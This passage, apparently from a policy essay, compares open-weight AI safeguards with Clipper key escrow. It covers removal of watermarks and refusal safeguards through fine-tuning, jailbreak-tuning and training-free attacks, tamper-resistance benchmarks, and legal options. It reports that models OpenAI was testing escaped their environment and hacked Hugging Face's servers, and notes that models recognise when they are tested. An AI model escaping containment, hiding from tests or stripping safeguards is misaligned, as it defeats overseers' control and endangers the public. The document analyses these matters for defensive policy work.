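with α chosen at random, and adjust θ so that the mixture produces marked text. In one common kind of merge, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. It took about three times as much computing as ordinary watermark training, or 48 hours of processor time on high-end graphics chips instead of 16. When they merged two fine-tuned copies of the same marked model, the result had a stronger mark than either copy, so merging can even restore some of what fine-tuning removed.

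More training on marked text also helps the watermark survive. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small model on about 9 billion marked tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector recognised 84% of its texts, compared with 73% for the usual version. They doubt this would be practical for large models, and longer fine-tuning would probably weaken the mark further.

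OpenStamp retained its mark better than its rivals when Bakshi and colleagues tried to remove it with 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text. But they used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and restricts how the weights can change. Gloaguen and colleagues had found that this form damages watermarks much less than training all the weights does, so the result does not show that OpenStamp would survive full fine-tuning.

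### Marks in images

Many image generators produce a compressed version of a picture, which a component called the decoder turns into pixels. *The Stable Signature* describes how to fine-tune the decoder so that every image contains the same hidden binary message. The developer first trains a separate program to read such messages, then adjusts the decoder until that program finds the chosen message in each picture. A developer could give each group of users a copy of the generator with a different message, and tell from an image which group's copy had made it.

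This message can identify a model or a group of users. Because the developer fixes it before release, it cannot include the creation time of a particular image, which California's disclosure law also requires.

In *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) removed the message by fine-tuning the model, and the images looked as good as before. Later designers tried to put the mark where removing it would do more damage to the model. According to *GaussMarker* (2025), AquaLoRA places it in the part of the generator that holds most of its learned information about images, to make it harder for people who have the weights to remove. This is a sensible idea, but the learned text watermarks were also spread through a model's main weights, and ordinary fine-tuning still weakened them.

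### Identifying the model instead of its output

Fingerprints have held up better in some tests, partly because they can be detected using a prompt that the developer designed or the whole file of weights, while a text watermark has to be detectable in a few hundred words that someone else chose.

Some developers fingerprint a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, with uneven results. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning reduced the success of one such scheme, HashChain, to nearly zero, and that another failed completely on some Llama models. In tests of a newer method, *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations.

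A watermark is more likely to survive accidental changes than a deliberate attack. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) identified four weaknesses common among existing fingerprinting schemes, and its attack on one scheme, ChainHash, succeeded every time. One weakness is that some of the secret prompts used to identify a model look like random characters, so whoever runs the model can recognise and block them.

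A fingerprint can also come from the weights themselves. *SELF* (2025) computes one from the singular values and related properties of the weight matrices. The fingerprint still matched a Llama model after fine-tuning heavy enough to clearly reduce the model's performance. This could help a hosting site establish that an uploaded file derives from a particular model. But the method requires access to the file, so it can't help a newspaper find out whether a model wrote a letter to the editor.

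### What "Watermarks in the Sand" proved

Even a mark that nobody could remove from the weights would have to survive in the output. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that a "strong" watermark, one that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without substantially lowering quality, is impossible under certain conditions. Let Q(x, y) be the quality of an answer y to a prompt x, from 0 to 1. The theorem assumes the following:

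- The detector flags an answer that has nothing to do with the secret key with probability at most ε_pos.
- The attacker can measure Q.
- The attacker has some way of making random changes to an answer, and each change keeps the quality at least as high with probability ε_pert or more.
- By accepting only changes that preserve quality, the attacker can get from any good answer to any other. After t accepted changes, the result hardly depends on the answer they started from.

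An attacker can then turn a marked answer into one that the detector does not flag, and whose quality is at least as high, with a probability of about

(1 − ε_pos) / 2

The number of attempted changes is at most proportional to t/ε_pert. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of unmarked answers, the attacker succeeds about 45% of the time. A fuller version of the theorem raises the success rate to close to 90% if the last condition also holds for lower-quality answers.

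This works because the random changes don't depend on the secret key. After enough of them, the answer doesn't depend on the key either, so the detector flags it no more often than unmarked text. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which watermark the developer used. The theorem applies whether the generating software or the weights produced the mark, so better training of the weights cannot get around it.

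But the theorem does not rule out weaker watermarks, which resist only specified changes such as a limited number of edits. It also does not guarantee that the new answer means the same as the old one. A different essay that would get the same grade is good enough for an assignment, but a different statement may not be good enough for someone who needs to conceal the origin of one exact statement. The theorem gives no practical limit on t, so t could be very large.

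Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks. For KGW, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) found the attack much less effective. It removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, and about 10% once human reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had dropped.

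They also tested two of the assumptions directly. After up to 1,000 changes, language models could still tell which of two starting texts an altered text came from in all 4,555 trials, so the starting text still mattered, contrary to the last assumption. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77% when checked against human opinions, so an attacker relying on it would accept many bad changes and reject good ones.

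These results show that the attack was inefficient with the tools of the time, but not that watermarks are hard to remove by other means. When Xue and colleagues had another model paraphrase OpenMark's texts, detection fell from 92% to 32% after one round, with a threshold that flagged about 1% of unmarked texts. Zhang and colleagues also predicted that their assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved, and a better judge of quality would remove one of the obstacles that Harel-Canada and colleagues found. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves a separate limit for the case in which each symbol of the output is corrupted independently, without assuming that the attacker can judge quality.

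### Who should hold the detection key?

A watermark's detection key is the closest technical parallel to an escrowed key. Both are secrets that someone has to guard, and both give their holder an ability other people lack. The detection key lets its holder recognise a model's output.

If only the developer has the key, schools, newspapers and courts have to ask the developer to check a text. They may have to hand over private documents, and they must trust the answer. The developer might be in another country, go out of business, or prefer not to confirm that its model wrote something embarrassing.

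Sharing the key widely solves these problems but weakens the watermark. Anyone who can run the detector can check whether their edits have removed the watermark, or look for text that passes as marked. Clipper had the same weakness, because every chip held the family key. An online checking service that keeps the key secret is safer, because its operator can limit the number of requests. But people can still use it to learn whether a particular edit worked, as they could with the free checking tools that California requires.

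For marks written directly into the weights, a leak can be even worse. The key in Christ and colleagues' scheme is the list of numbers that the developer added to the weights, so anyone who has it can subtract them to remove the mark. OpenStamp's detector needs the original weights because it compares how probable a text is under the marked model and under the original. Bakshi and colleagues therefore tell developers to keep the original weights private, and the method is useless for models whose unmarked weights are already public. If the secret leaks, the developer can only put a new mark in the next model. Unlike a stolen escrow key, a stolen detection key exposes no private conversations, but it makes the watermark less reliable as evidence.

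Anyone can check an ordinary digital signature, but only someone with the signing key can make one, and Zhang and colleagues cite a text watermark that works this way. With an open-weight model, however, the signing key would have to be somewhere in the files that people download. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a different scheme, in which the owner of a master key issues restricted keys that work only on certain kinds of output. A school might get a key that checks essays but not news reports. This would limit the damage from a leak, although a student who obtained the school's key could still use it to check whether an altered essay carried the watermark.

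Gloaguen and colleagues do not consider forgery a fundamental problem for open models. Anyone can already make the model itself produce harmful text with a genuine mark, so the mark was never evidence that the developer approved of the content. That answers the concern about the developer's reputation, but forgery can still harm other people. Someone could add a mark to a genuine photograph or another student's essay to discredit it as AI-generated. Gu and colleagues also question whether a watermark is enough evidence to blame a particular model, since other models can learn to produce the same mark.

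### What a removable mark can still do

Zhang and colleagues list several uses for weak watermarks: helping developers keep AI-generated text out of training data, tracing content that people copy without changes, and making cheating or mass disinformation less convenient. These uses all depend on many people not trying to remove the watermark. A student who pastes an answer from an unmodified model into an essay is easy to catch, and so is one who runs a compressed copy on a laptop.

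Many people who never think about watermarks use models that someone else has modified. In early 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues counted nearly 200,000 modified models on Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads. Scharff and colleagues reported over 40,000 merged models there. A careless user of one of these models may produce unmarked text without knowing it. The watermark therefore covers careless users less completely than Clipper's escrow did, because a Clipper telephone kept sending valid LEAFs unless its owner interfered.

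A weakened watermark also makes accusations less reliable. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 900 written by students and 100 generated with a watermarked model. Xue and colleagues' detector recognised 92% of texts from the unmodified model, at a threshold that wrongly flagged about 1% of other texts. It would flag 92 generated essays and about 9 student-written ones, so about one accusation in eleven would be false. If the 100 essays came instead from a version fine-tuned on mathematics for 1,500 steps, the detector would flag only 17 of them and the same 9 student-written ones, so about one accusation in three would be false.

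The university could raise the threshold to protect honest students, but it would then miss even more generated essays. It also could not assume that an unmarked essay was a student's own work, because the student might have used a modified model or one that never had a watermark.

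## How costly must removal be for a safeguard to count?

NIST defended the Clipper chip in 1994 by arguing that evading escrow took users time and effort. That defence is much weaker for an open-weight model, because one person can remove a safeguard and publish the result for others to use. No safeguard in the weights is impossible to remove, so a law that required lasting safeguards would have to define how difficult removal must be. Lawmakers could also assume that somebody will remove the safeguards and consider what the model could then do. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models on that assumption before releasing them in August 2025.

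### One removal, many users

Suppose 10,000 people want to get around a safeguard. With Clipper, one of them can write the forging program for the whole group, but each person's card still has to search for a false LEAF in every session. If everyone has 100 sessions a year and a search takes 42 minutes, each card spends 70 hours a year searching.

With a model, one skilled person spends 200 hours removing the refusals and uploads the altered file. Nobody else has to repeat that work, and the other users spend ten minutes each downloading the file. Spread over 10,000 people, the 200 hours come to 72 seconds each, so the average effort is about 11 minutes per user.

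Suppose the designers make both mechanisms ten times harder to defeat. Each Clipper user would then need 700 hours a year, and most would give up. Stripping the safeguard from the model would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, but each user's share would rise to only 22 minutes.

In symbols, a Clipper user pays s · c, where s is the number of sessions and c the cost of evading escrow in one of them. A user of a stripped model pays

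C / N + d

where C is the removal cost, N the number of users and d the cost of obtaining and running a copy. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero. A high C protects the public only if it is more than anyone willing to publish the result can pay.

A stripped model can have many users. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 stripped models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. At that average, a removal that cost $10,000 would come to 65 cents per download. The typical model has fewer downloads, because the most popular ones raise the average; the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million. The number of users may also be lower than the number of downloads, since one person can download a file several times.

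If a hosting site deletes a stripped model, copies also remain under other accounts and on other sites. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original stripped models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of which other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies, which makes them an obvious first target for hosting sites, and the models of one of the three have since disappeared from Hugging Face. C is also falling. In late 2025 someone released a tool that automates the removal, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

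The cost d is not always small. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced groups. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast, far more than an ordinary laptop can load. But this protection comes from the model's size, not the safeguard. It also weakens if somebody with the hardware sells access to a model whose safeguards have been removed, as at least one company in 10a Labs' survey does with smaller models.

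### Measuring tamper resistance

A claim that a model resists tampering means little until the tester specifies the attacks. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a certificate of resistance relative to a stated family of attacks, a dataset and a threshold for success. A certificate for one attack does not show resistance to another. The definition starts counting training steps after any preparation of the model, so a certificate about the compute an attack requires has to specify the preparation separately. This matters for defences such as SpecDef, where much of the attacker's work is restructuring the model before training starts.

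Testers also disagree about how to measure the difficulty of removal. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computing power and effort as competing measures. They also find that outside results often differ from designers' claims, as they did with TAR.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to put such comparisons on a common basis. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, five of which had built-in defences. Of their nine attacks, two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one disturbed the model's internal signals without changing its weights. An attack that fails at one learning rate may succeed at another, so they had a program try 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack.

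From those 40 attempts they kept the most harmful model that was still useful. If H(a) is the harmfulness of the model after attempt a, U(a) its score on a general exam and U₀ its exam score before the attack, the result is

max H(a), subject to U(a) ≥ 0.9 · U₀

H runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. A model that scored 45% on the exam before the attack must still score at least 40.5% afterwards. Without this limit, the search selects models that the attack has badly damaged. One version of Qwen3-8B looked very harmful, but its exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so its answers would have been of little use.

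For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 within the limit. Jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with prompts designed to get around refusals, was the most effective attack on 14 models. It produced an average harmfulness of 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, so an attacker gains little by choosing the best method.

Differences between models were also modest. Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models ended up slightly less harmful than their base models, while instruction-tuned Llama 3 models ended up more harmful than theirs. Larger models were no more resistant. In a smaller trial, one fine-tuning attack raised the score of a Llama model with 70 billion weights to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion.

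Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models, and two others severely damaged the Llama models' general ability. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. The workshop abstract of *TamperBench* said a defence called Triplet was often the most robust, but the full paper does not identify a best defence, so a regulator would be unwise to name any defence in a rule.

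The benchmark tests refusals and not missing knowledge, so its results do not count against data filtering.

### When a safeguard survives by ruining the model

*TamperTest* measures the whole course of an attack instead of the best result. Its designers fine-tune a model for 500 steps and test it every 100. Safety S is the share of questions on dangerous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability C is its average accuracy on three general tests. The final score is the average over the attack of

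S(t) · C(t)

where t is the training step. Multiplication keeps a model from scoring well on only one of the two. A model with S = 0.9 and C = 0.1 scores 0.09, whereas one with 0.5 on both scores 0.25, although the two numbers add up to 1 in each case.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 0.316 |
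| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

The TAR model came last of eleven even though its safety averaged 0.917, because its capability averaged only 0.144. The paper's text gives its overall score as 0.161. Random guessing on four-option questions would give a safety of 0.75, so the TAR model answered fewer questions correctly than guessing would, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Hossain and colleagues saw the same problem on their exam, where the published TAR model left out the required letter in 22% of its responses. Even when they gave credit for correct answers in the wrong form, it scored 24%, while the other defended models scored at least 40%.

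If an attack ruins the model, the defence has worked, because the attacker has nothing useful to publish. But if the defence had already ruined the model before release, every legitimate user is left with a worse model, and a wrongdoer will simply download a better one. A test that measures only harmful answers after the attack cannot distinguish these cases. *TamperBench*'s 10% limit can't either, because it compares the attacked model with the defended one and leaves out any ability already lost to the defence. A fair test has to report general ability before the defence, at release and after the attack.

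*TamperTest*'s average has its own weakness as a legal measure. *TamperTest* argues that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. This is reasonable if every user has to carry out the attack. But when one person can run all 500 steps and publish the final version, other users get the model in that state, so the delay provides little protection.

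### Removal without training

Both benchmarks and most of the defences concentrate on fine-tuning. Two studies from 2026 found that cheaper methods that involve no training often work as well. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. On three collections of harmful prompts, the attacks raised the share that the models complied with to between 16% and 96%. Before the attacks, the share was below 10% in every case except one, a TAR model that complied with 29% of one collection.

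TAR held up better than SEAM. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the more effective of the two methods succeeded on 26% to 62% of prompts against TAR and 73% to 96% against SEAM. Kuo and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of up to 96 variants of the method worked, which overstates what a single attempt would achieve. But ten variants chosen in advance achieved, on average, 85% of the full set's success rate. Adding the new methods to the defence's training lowered their success by only 10% to 20%.

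*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports substantial increases in harmful answers from three other models, including one whose developers had built safety into its original training. It recommends testing models at the level of prompts, internal signals and weights before release.

These results pose a problem for any rule that uses training steps to measure how hard a safeguard is to remove, because a model could resist 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and still comply with harmful requests after an attack that involves no training.

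### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

A developer can avoid the question of how costly removal must be by removing the safeguards itself and measuring what the model can then do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and at least $1 million for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then tried to do what that attacker would do.

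The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology they used specialised questions, laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find, and a web browser. For cybersecurity they used 264 hacking exercises.

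They compared the results with OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below that threshold, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

- In biology, the maliciously trained model beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. It remained below human experts at finding errors in protocols. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.
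- In cybersecurity, extra training hardly helped. Every model tested failed to complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.
- On most biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged that publishing it might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and OpenAI released it.

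The test was much more demanding than checking whether the released model refused. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. But the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues also did not maliciously train the rival open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is a safer error than making it look less dangerous.

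Outsiders had a limited role. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR regarded five of its six most urgent requests as met. In the sixth, it had asked for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them, so readers who see the model's scores cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

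METR also noted that its review did not cover an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and then published the new weights. This exclusion is hard to justify in a worst-case test, because anyone could then use the weights the start-up published.

In 2025 it was reassuring that an open-weight model did no better than the best closed ones, because the closed models were below the danger threshold in cybersecurity. The comparison is no longer reassuring. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

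Open-weight models have also improved. In an official evaluation that Forkast reported, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for American frontier models. OpenAI had used a different simulation, so the result is not directly comparable with gpt-oss's zero. TechInformed reported that on 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, whereas the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work, so a wrongdoer would not have needed to remove them.

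### Three possible legal standards

A legislature could regulate these risks by requiring a model to withstand a set amount of attack, by limiting what the model can do after an attack, or by limiting what it adds to the models people can already download.

| Standard | What the developer must show | How to game it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack budget | The safeguard survives listed attacks up to a set cost | Train against the listed attacks only | Computing gets cheaper and attackers find new methods |
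| Worst-case capability limit | The model stays below a danger threshold with its safeguards removed | Make a weak attempt at drawing out dangerous abilities | Better tools make a published model more capable |
| Added risk | The model is little more dangerous than existing ones | Choose favourable comparisons, or let a rival publish first | Every release raises the baseline |

A fixed budget is the easiest to enforce because the developer knows the test in advance and an inspector can repeat it. But *TamperBench* shows that a pass could be badly misleading. Hossain and colleagues tuned the defence Booster against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data, and harmfulness after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. After the full-strength attack, every tuned version still scored 0.82 or higher. A developer could therefore satisfy a law based on the weak attack with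 a model that offered almost no protection from a serious attacker. Casper and colleagues warn that poor tests encourage such superficial safeguards.

A larger budget would be of limited help. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost just tens of dollars. A budget set in dollars would be more meaningful than one set in steps, but the protection would shrink after release. If the price of computing halved every two years, a safeguard that cost $100,000 to remove at release would cost $25,000 to remove four years later. Fixed budgets make more sense for accidental removal, because a hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes does not search for the settings that most damage the safeguard.

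A worst-case limit does not depend on the safeguard lasting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise holds that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires testing it under malicious fine-tuning. The tester has to try hard, but a developer who wants to publish the model has an incentive to use small datasets and poor tools and to stop training early. It can be difficult to tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a weak attempt. Tse and colleagues add that leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Published thresholds and outside testers with full access to the weights would make evasion harder, though not impossible.

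The limit also needs a margin, since people will keep improving the tools around a model after its release. Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer loses control of the model at release. They also recommend letting thresholds vary with society's defences. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, could make the same biological ability less dangerous, so a number fixed in statute might become either too strict or too lenient.

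The main objection to a worst-case limit is that it can forbid a release that would make no practical difference. If three equally capable models are already on Hugging Face, blocking a fourth deprives researchers and companies of a product without hindering wrongdoers. An added-risk standard avoids this problem but invites a race, because the first developer to publish, who may be in another country, makes the next release lawful.

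Small permitted increases can also add up. Suppose the law allows each new model to score at most 3 points above the best existing open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability. If the best model scores 40 today, ten successive releases could legally raise the top score to 70. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem in their own method and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

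The choice of baseline matters just as much. A fair baseline would include only what a wrongdoer can get from a closed model with its safeguards running. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone might get by tricking the model. This understates the risk the open model adds if o3's real safeguards block most attempts.

For harms as severe as a biological weapon, the worst-case limit is the best of the three, because it holds even when safeguards are easy to remove and competitors have been careless. Added risk is more useful for deciding how thoroughly to test. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well behind. They would allow full release only if the risk remained broadly acceptable even from versions stripped of their safeguards and versions trained for malicious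 use. Z.AI, one of the organisations behind the proposal, publishes open-weight models itself, so at least one developer is prepared to endorse such a test in principle.

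## Do the political and economic causes of escrow's failure apply to open weights?

Two causes of key escrow's failure apply just as strongly to open-weight models: foreign companies supply good alternatives, and much of the American technology industry opposes restrictions. The free-speech objection is probably weaker for weights than it was for encryption software. Governments also have an advantage they lacked in the 1990s, because very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. A government can therefore control what its own developers publish if it acts before release, but it has hardly more power over weights that are already public than it had over PGP.

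### Foreign supply

In the 1990s officials could reply that few people used foreign encryption products, but they could not say the same of Chinese open-weight models today. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. An American law that applied only to American developers would not cover any of these four models.

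Leading open-weight models are also close to the frontier in hacking ability. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they lag closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI based the new estimate on GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of February, and on longer simulated attacks it matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it used only a few of them. It does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

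Despite this progress, limiting access to closed models is still useful, because even a few months give software companies time to repair flaws before the same abilities become freely available. Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that such limits are now pointless. The gap also remains large on hard tasks. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the strongest closed models completed the simulated attack on a corporate network in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in one. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, and a criminal who has to get past them may get more use from a weaker model that never refuses.

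The United States could try to keep Chinese models out instead. Axios reported that some officials considered banning American companies from using them and that the administration weighed sanctions against the laboratories. Dario Amodei argued in the Anthropic statement that such a ban would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published by the legal-policy site Truth on the Market, adds that the conduct Washington complained of had little to do with open weights. Officials accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, of training the model on answers obtained deceptively from Anthropic's Fable and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand to do so.

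International agreement might be easier to reach than it was for escrow. Escrow needed the cooperation of every country with a software industry, while a limit on publishing frontier models currently depends mainly on the United States and China. Amodei thinks China might accept limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons out of self-interest. Hedlin argues that the United States needs frontier open-weight models of its own first, because otherwise China may see any proposed limit as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety criteria. The plan relies on guardrails that people cannot easily remove, but no developer has yet produced any that withstand determined users who have the weights.

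### Industry opposition

By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed the industry letter supporting open weights, available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The letter argues that open weights let schools, hospitals and small companies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and let customers keep control of their data. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

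The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control published weights and modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to tie protections to demonstrated harms. Amodei agrees with much of this but disputes the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. A capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

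The coalition is at least as broad as the one that opposed escrow, but its interests are different. In the 1990s the leading opponents were companies that would have had to build escrow into their own products. Many of the 2026 signatories sell chips or cloud services, or build products on other companies' models. A ban would deprive them of customers or a cheap component, but a duty to test the few most capable models before release would fall mainly on other companies. The letter does not oppose such testing, and it praises the testing that open models make possible. Industry's objections to a ban are therefore weak evidence that industry would defeat a narrower rule.

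### Would users switch to a model without safeguards?

In at least one case, users have already switched models after a refusal. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. According to *America Should Out-Open China*, an essay from the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, Hugging Face first investigated with commercial models, which refused to process the attack commands. The company finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the compromised passwords and keys in-house.

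One incident can't show how often this happens. Most people never ask a model to analyse an attack, so they may not notice a safeguard that applies only to such requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many users complained that its safeguards were too broad. Even so, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, a larger audience than Clipper ever attracted.

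Low prices may also draw more users to open-weight models than the lack of safeguards does. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Safeguards are most likely to drive away people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as security staff and virologists. How many leave depends partly on the safeguard. A security company can strip refusals from an open-weight model in an afternoon, so refusals give it little reason to switch. If the developer has filtered the relevant knowledge out of the training data, the company will probably choose another model. Developers would therefore lose more of these users under a mandate for filtering, the more durable safeguard, as long as a comparable unfiltered model was available.

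### Are weights protected speech?

Opponents of licensing often cite the encryption lawsuits, in which some American courts treated source code as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, shows that these cases are weaker precedents than their reputation suggests. An appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government settled before that panel ruled. In 2000, another appeals court held in Peter Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001 a third court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, although it accepted that the program's code was speech.

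Rozenshtein argues that weights differ from source code because people don't use them to communicate ideas. A programmer can read source code and see what its author meant, but even an expert can't read meaning from billions of numbers. Weights mainly control what a computer does. They contain information about how the model works, but any object contains information about how it works. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the padlock. If that were enough to make an object speech, the distinction between speech and conduct would disappear.

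Others focus on what the weights produce. An essay on the legal site Lawfare describes language models as models of expressive activity and argues that courts should give them the strongest protection. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on the public's right to receive information from any source and a company's right to make editorial choices about training data and guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's answer is not a message from one person to another, since it may express an opinion that nobody at the company shares, but accepts that the First Amendment sets some limits on AI laws.

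Rozenshtein's argument about weights as files is more convincing, but it does not settle whether a law may stop people from using them. Rozenshtein concedes that a government cannot ban a video game merely because its machine code isn't speech. Users might similarly object if a restriction on weights kept them from using a model at all, though their objection would be weaker if they could use a comparable model through a hosted service.

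Another problem with a licensing rule is that it requires permission before publication, which American courts call a prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but still classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the First Amendment status of weights unclear, but still recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system.

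The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. It required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time, to go to court if it wanted to prevent a showing, and to prove its case there. A licensing rule for weights could follow the same procedure:

1. The statute defines dangerous capabilities and the tests for them, without reference to the opinions a model expresses.
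2. A developer submits the model and waits for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days.
3. If the model fails, the government has to ask a court to block publication, and bears the burden of proof.
4. The developer keeps the weights private until the court makes a prompt decision. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may publish.

The Trump administration's existing framework would be hard to defend by these standards. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the government had not released the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

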